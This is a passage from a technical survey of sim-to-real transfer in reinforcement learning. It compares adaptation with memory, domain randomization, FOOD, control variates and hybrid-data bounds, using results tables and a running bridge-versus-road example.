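A policy with memory can do better than one that compromises across different dynamics, because it can use recent experience to estimate the current dynamics. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) is a widely used version of this approach. In simulation, one network compresses the true parameters, such as mass and friction, into a short code that the policy takes as input. A second network learns to estimate this code from recent states and actions, and it replaces the first on the robot, where the true parameters are unknown.

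The designer still has to list the parameters. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the method brittle when the real change isn't on the list or occurs during a run. They also argue that a list can separate changes the policy should treat alike, since a heavier load and higher friction both show up as resistance to acceleration. Their alternative learns the code by predicting the next state from recent history, and trains the code to be similar for histories from the same simulated dynamics and different for histories from different dynamics. On simulated robots, this approach outperformed methods based on listed parameters under severe shifts, including unmodelled and changing ones.

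They also prove a bound on regret that grows with the encoder's sensitivity, which is how much the code changes when the distribution of histories changes. They acknowledge that low sensitivity is not enough, because an encoder that gives every history the same code has zero sensitivity but is useless. The bound also includes a term for the difference between the best achievable returns in the source and target, which no encoder can reduce.

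Chen and colleagues worked out when randomized training with memory should succeed. They assume that the target is one of the M simulators used in training, all equally likely, and that training finds the policy with the best average return. If some policy has a regret of at most C in every simulator, then the trained policy's average regret is also at most C, because its average return is at least as high. Regret is never negative, so the trained policy's regret in any single simulator is at most MC.

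The next step is to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, such a policy can try that action in that state to identify its environment, and then act optimally. Its regret over H steps grows only with the cube of log H, if the number of simulators and other properties of the problem are fixed. Without clear differences, the bound grows with √H, so the loss per step still shrinks towards zero as H increases. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can improve on √H growth in the worst case, and that the loss per step need not shrink for a policy without memory.

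All this requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time, and the bridge violates that condition. A policy with memory that crosses ten steps safely has evidence favouring the lower risk by only (0.99/0.90)^10 = 2.6 to 1, and by then it has reached the town. A fall is stronger evidence but comes too late to use. Chen and colleagues prove that without the condition, regret can grow in proportion to H, which is as fast as any policy's regret can grow. If someone put the agent back at the fork after each fall and it made journeys all day, a few falls would be enough to make it take the road for the rest of the day.

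The factor M in the argument also matters. If 99 of 100 simulators have a 1% risk and one has 10%, the bridge's average value is 0.734, so the agent takes it and loses 0.383 if the target matches the riskier simulator. For continuous parameters, the bound divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the target. If there are five independent parameters and a tenth of each range counts as close, that probability is 1 in 100,000. This is consistent with the reports that heavy randomization does worse than mild randomization, although a loose upper bound can't prove that it will.

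### Correcting with target data

Fine-tuning continues training in the target environment. It needs no model of the gap and can correct any error the agent encounters, but the agent has to make its mistakes in the target. If it starts with the simulator's value of 0.739 for the bridge and moves that estimate a tenth of the way to each observed return, one fall lowers the estimate to 0.665, just below the road's value. An agent that always picks the higher value then never returns to the bridge. Avoiding the bridge is correct at a 10% risk. At a 1% risk, the bridge is the better route, but about one crossing in ten ends in a fall, and a fall on the first crossing would make the agent abandon it permanently.

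With only a few target runs, it may be safer to use them as a guide for further training in the source. In FOOD, the method of Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023), in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained in the source makes five runs in the target. Training then continues in the source with a penalty for transitions that look unlike those runs. An imitation-learning algorithm supplies the penalty, so FOOD doesn't need access to the simulator's parameters. The justification is the bound

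J_tar(π) ≥ J_src(π) − (2R_max/(1−γ)) × TV(ν_src, ν_tar),

where R_max is the largest reward per step, ν is the distribution of transitions that the policy produces in each environment, and TV is the total variation distance. A policy whose runs look the same in both environments can't lose much on transfer.

The table gives returns in the target environment for five of the eight tasks. "Action noise" is ordinary training in the source environment with random noise added to the commands, and DARC is the classifier-based reward correction described earlier.

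| Task | Source training only | Action noise | DARC | FOOD | Trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken joint | 1,793 | 3,341 | 2,501 | 3,921 | 5,844 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier | 3,797 | 7,443 | 4,165 | 4,519 | 11,233 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 1,427 | 6,277 | 3,302 | 3,289 | 9,455 |
| Minitaur, better motor model | 8.9 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 27.1 |
| Pendulum, gravity | −1,964 | −2,312 | −3,511 | −2,327 | −406 |

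Across all eight tasks, FOOD recovered a median of 36% of the performance difference between training in the source environment and training in the target environment, versus 10% for action noise and 4% for DARC. Noise was far better on the two tasks with changed mass and friction but made the Minitaur policy worse, so robustness helps only against some kinds of mismatch. On the pendulum, the version of FOOD that the bound supports did slightly worse than no correction, while a version that compares only the visited states scored −485.

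A penalty that is too weak leaves the original policy almost unchanged, while one that was too strong made the Minitaur policy worse than source training alone. Daoudi and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each task and acknowledge that they know of no accurate way to do this when target data are scarce. An engineer with five runs should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

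FOOD could fail outright on the bridge. Daoudi and colleagues discard runs that went badly in the target environment so that the agent doesn't imitate them, but here those runs are the falls that show the danger. At a 10% risk, at least one of five crossings succeeds 88% of the time, and the agent is then encouraged to repeat a crossing that succeeded by luck.

Staying near observed runs also doesn't supply useful transitions that the source lacks. To add them, Van and colleagues favour source transitions that are likely in the target, then create artificial ones by averaging a source transition with a target transition, using random weights that usually put the result close to one of the two. This could help, since their bound has a separate term for the value of next states that the source never produces. But a state halfway between two real ones may be physically impossible. They avoid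 the most obvious case by using the target transition unchanged whenever either transition ends an episode.

### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use the simulator in a way that keeps its errors out of the critic's average update. The idea is the one that let simulated runs sharpen an estimate of a real success rate. For each real transition, they reset the simulator to the same state, apply the same action, and compute the update that the critic would have made from the simulated next state. The corrected update is

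g = g_real − λ (g_sim for the real states and actions − average g_sim over many simulated ones).

Weighting the simulated states and actions to match how often they occur in the target gives both terms in the bracket the same average. The simulator's errors then cancel, so the average update is the same as with real data alone. The bracket affects only the noise in the update, by compensating for unusual states in the real data. It compensates less well if the simulator is bad, and the best λ is then close to zero.

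In tests on a simulated humanoid with altered gravity, mixing source and target data gave the most accurate values when target data were scarcest. With more than about 2,000 target samples, the control variate was more accurate and kept improving, while mixing levelled off. When agents trained in the simulator continued training in the target, the methods were hard to tell apart at small and medium gaps. At a large gap, the control variate was clearly best on Ant and tied with VGDF for best on Walker2d.

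The method needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state, which rules out many tasks where sensors show only part of the state. The exact guarantee also assumes that the weights are known, but in practice a classifier estimates them. The simulator can't reduce the randomness in what happens after a given action, so here too it hardly reduces the number of real crossings of the bridge needed. The method also can't select a route that is missing from the target data, because simulated steps there get a weight of zero.

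### What source data can buy

Control variates give up most of what a good simulator could offer in exchange for protection from a bad one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, calculate how good the exchange can be for an agent that has N recorded source episodes and can run K episodes in the target. They assume a known limit ν on the L1 distance between source and target dynamics. For any learning method, there are problems on which the final policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times

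min{ H√(SM/K), H²ν + H√(S/(K/M + N/C)) }.

Here S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode, each with a reward of at most 1. C measures how poorly the source recordings cover what the best target policy does, and M is the smaller of C and the number of actions. The left-hand expression is the error from target data alone. More source data shrink the square root in the right-hand expression but don't change H²ν. Even unlimited source data can't guarantee an error below the smaller of H²ν and the error from target data alone.

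The two are equal at K = SM/(H²ν²). In a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the size used in the paper's experiments, this is 1,600 target episodes for ν = 0.01 and 400 for ν = 0.02, ignoring constants. Doubling the mismatch therefore divides the number of episodes by four. Beyond that number, the agent has no reason to keep using the source data.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm for learning in the target environment makes two optimistic estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one. The first estimate uses only target data, while the second uses pooled source and target data and adds an allowance for the shift. Suppose the simulated bridge has a 10% risk and the engineer knows this is off by at most 5 percentage points. The most optimistic value is then 0.489, at a risk of 5%, so the agent can rule out the bridge without ever crossing it in the real environment. If the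 simulator may be off by 9 points, the optimistic value is 0.739 and the agent has to try the bridge. Source data therefore reduce the number of real trials most for actions that are clearly bad, and not at all for actions whose disadvantage is smaller than the allowance. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret during learning both show this pattern, but they differ by a factor that depends on H.

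The same example shows why some knowledge of the shift is necessary. Suppose the simulated risk is 10%, and the real risk is 10% in one target and 1% in another. An agent that trusts the simulator and skips the bridge avoids falls in the first target. In the second, it keeps losing 0.071 per journey, whereas an agent without the simulator would have tried the bridge and found the better route. The source data and everything the agent sees on the road are identical in both targets, so no method can skip the bridge trials in the first without risking that loss in the second. Wu and colleagues cite Cheung and Lyu's proof of this for single-decision problems, a special case of reinforcement learning.

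An agent can try to learn the size of the shift as it goes. Wu and colleagues do this by running versions of the algorithm with different allowances for the shift and favouring those that get more reward. When the shift is large, the guarantee for this method is worse than the guarantee for ignoring the source by a factor of H√(SA), where A is the number of actions. That factor is 160 for the small grid. Knowledge of the shift has to come from outside the source data, for example from physics, a test on the target, or experience with similar machines.

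### Accuracy everywhere or accuracy where it matters

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for accurate physics throughout or only where errors would change a decision. The exact formula for the performance gap supports the selective approach, because errors in unvisited states and errors that don't affect later value add nothing to the gap. A modeller with limited time or a limited network has to accept some errors, and the selective approach puts them where they least affect performance. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a learned model that was most accurate near high-return behaviour led to better control than one with uniform accuracy. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025), an inner loop trains a policy in the simulator, and an outer loop adjusts the simulator's parameters to improve the policy's real performance, whether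 or not the simulator's predictions become more accurate.

The argument for accurate physics is that nobody knows in advance which states will matter. Training moves the policy into new states, often because the simulator is wrong there, and the task may also change. Suppose an engineer tunes the simulated risk only until the agent correctly picks the road, and stops at 5%. Roadworks then lengthen the road to 40 steps, which lowers its value to 0.446. In the tuned simulator the bridge is worth 0.489, so the agent crosses it, although its true value is 0.285. With the measured risk of 10%, the agent would have chosen correctly both times. The legged-robot results also support this argument, since replacing a wrong motor model with an accurate one turned immediate falls into reliable walking.

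Both positions support modelling motors well, because motors affect nearly every state a robot visits, and few people on either side would measure the texture of planks that no policy steps on. They differ mainly on how much the policy and the task will change after the simulator is built. For one fixed task with frequent real tests, tuning the simulator for policy performance is probably the better choice, although each outer step requires real runs. A simulator that many teams will use for years should model the physics accurately. In either case, something has to limit how far the optimiser can exploit the simulator's inaccurate regions, and Jakobi's solution of randomising everything he hadn't modelled carefully still seems sensible.

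### From diagnosis to response

The table pairs common findings with a first response and the failure to watch for.

| Diagnosis | First response | Watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A known parameter is wrong and tests can reveal it | System identification | Recordings that miss the states the new policy visits |
| No parameter setting reproduces the recordings | Learned residual model | A policy that exploits the correction outside its data |
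| Dynamics vary between runs, and mistakes are recoverable | Randomization and a policy with memory | A target outside the range, or rare within it |
| Dynamics are uncertain, and one mistake ends the run | Worst-case training, with larger errors allowed only where the simulator is doubtful | Missing a route that is in fact safe |
| Five or ten target runs, and a simulator that can't be adjusted | Penalty for leaving the observed runs | Successful runs that were lucky |
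| Thousands of target transitions, and a simulator that can start from recorded states | Control variate or fine-tuning | Actions missing from the target data |
| The target data lack the action in question | A small experiment in the target | The cost of each failed trial |
| Nobody can bound the size of the shift | Target data first, with the simulator as a source of candidate policies | Trusting the simulator's ranking of those policies |
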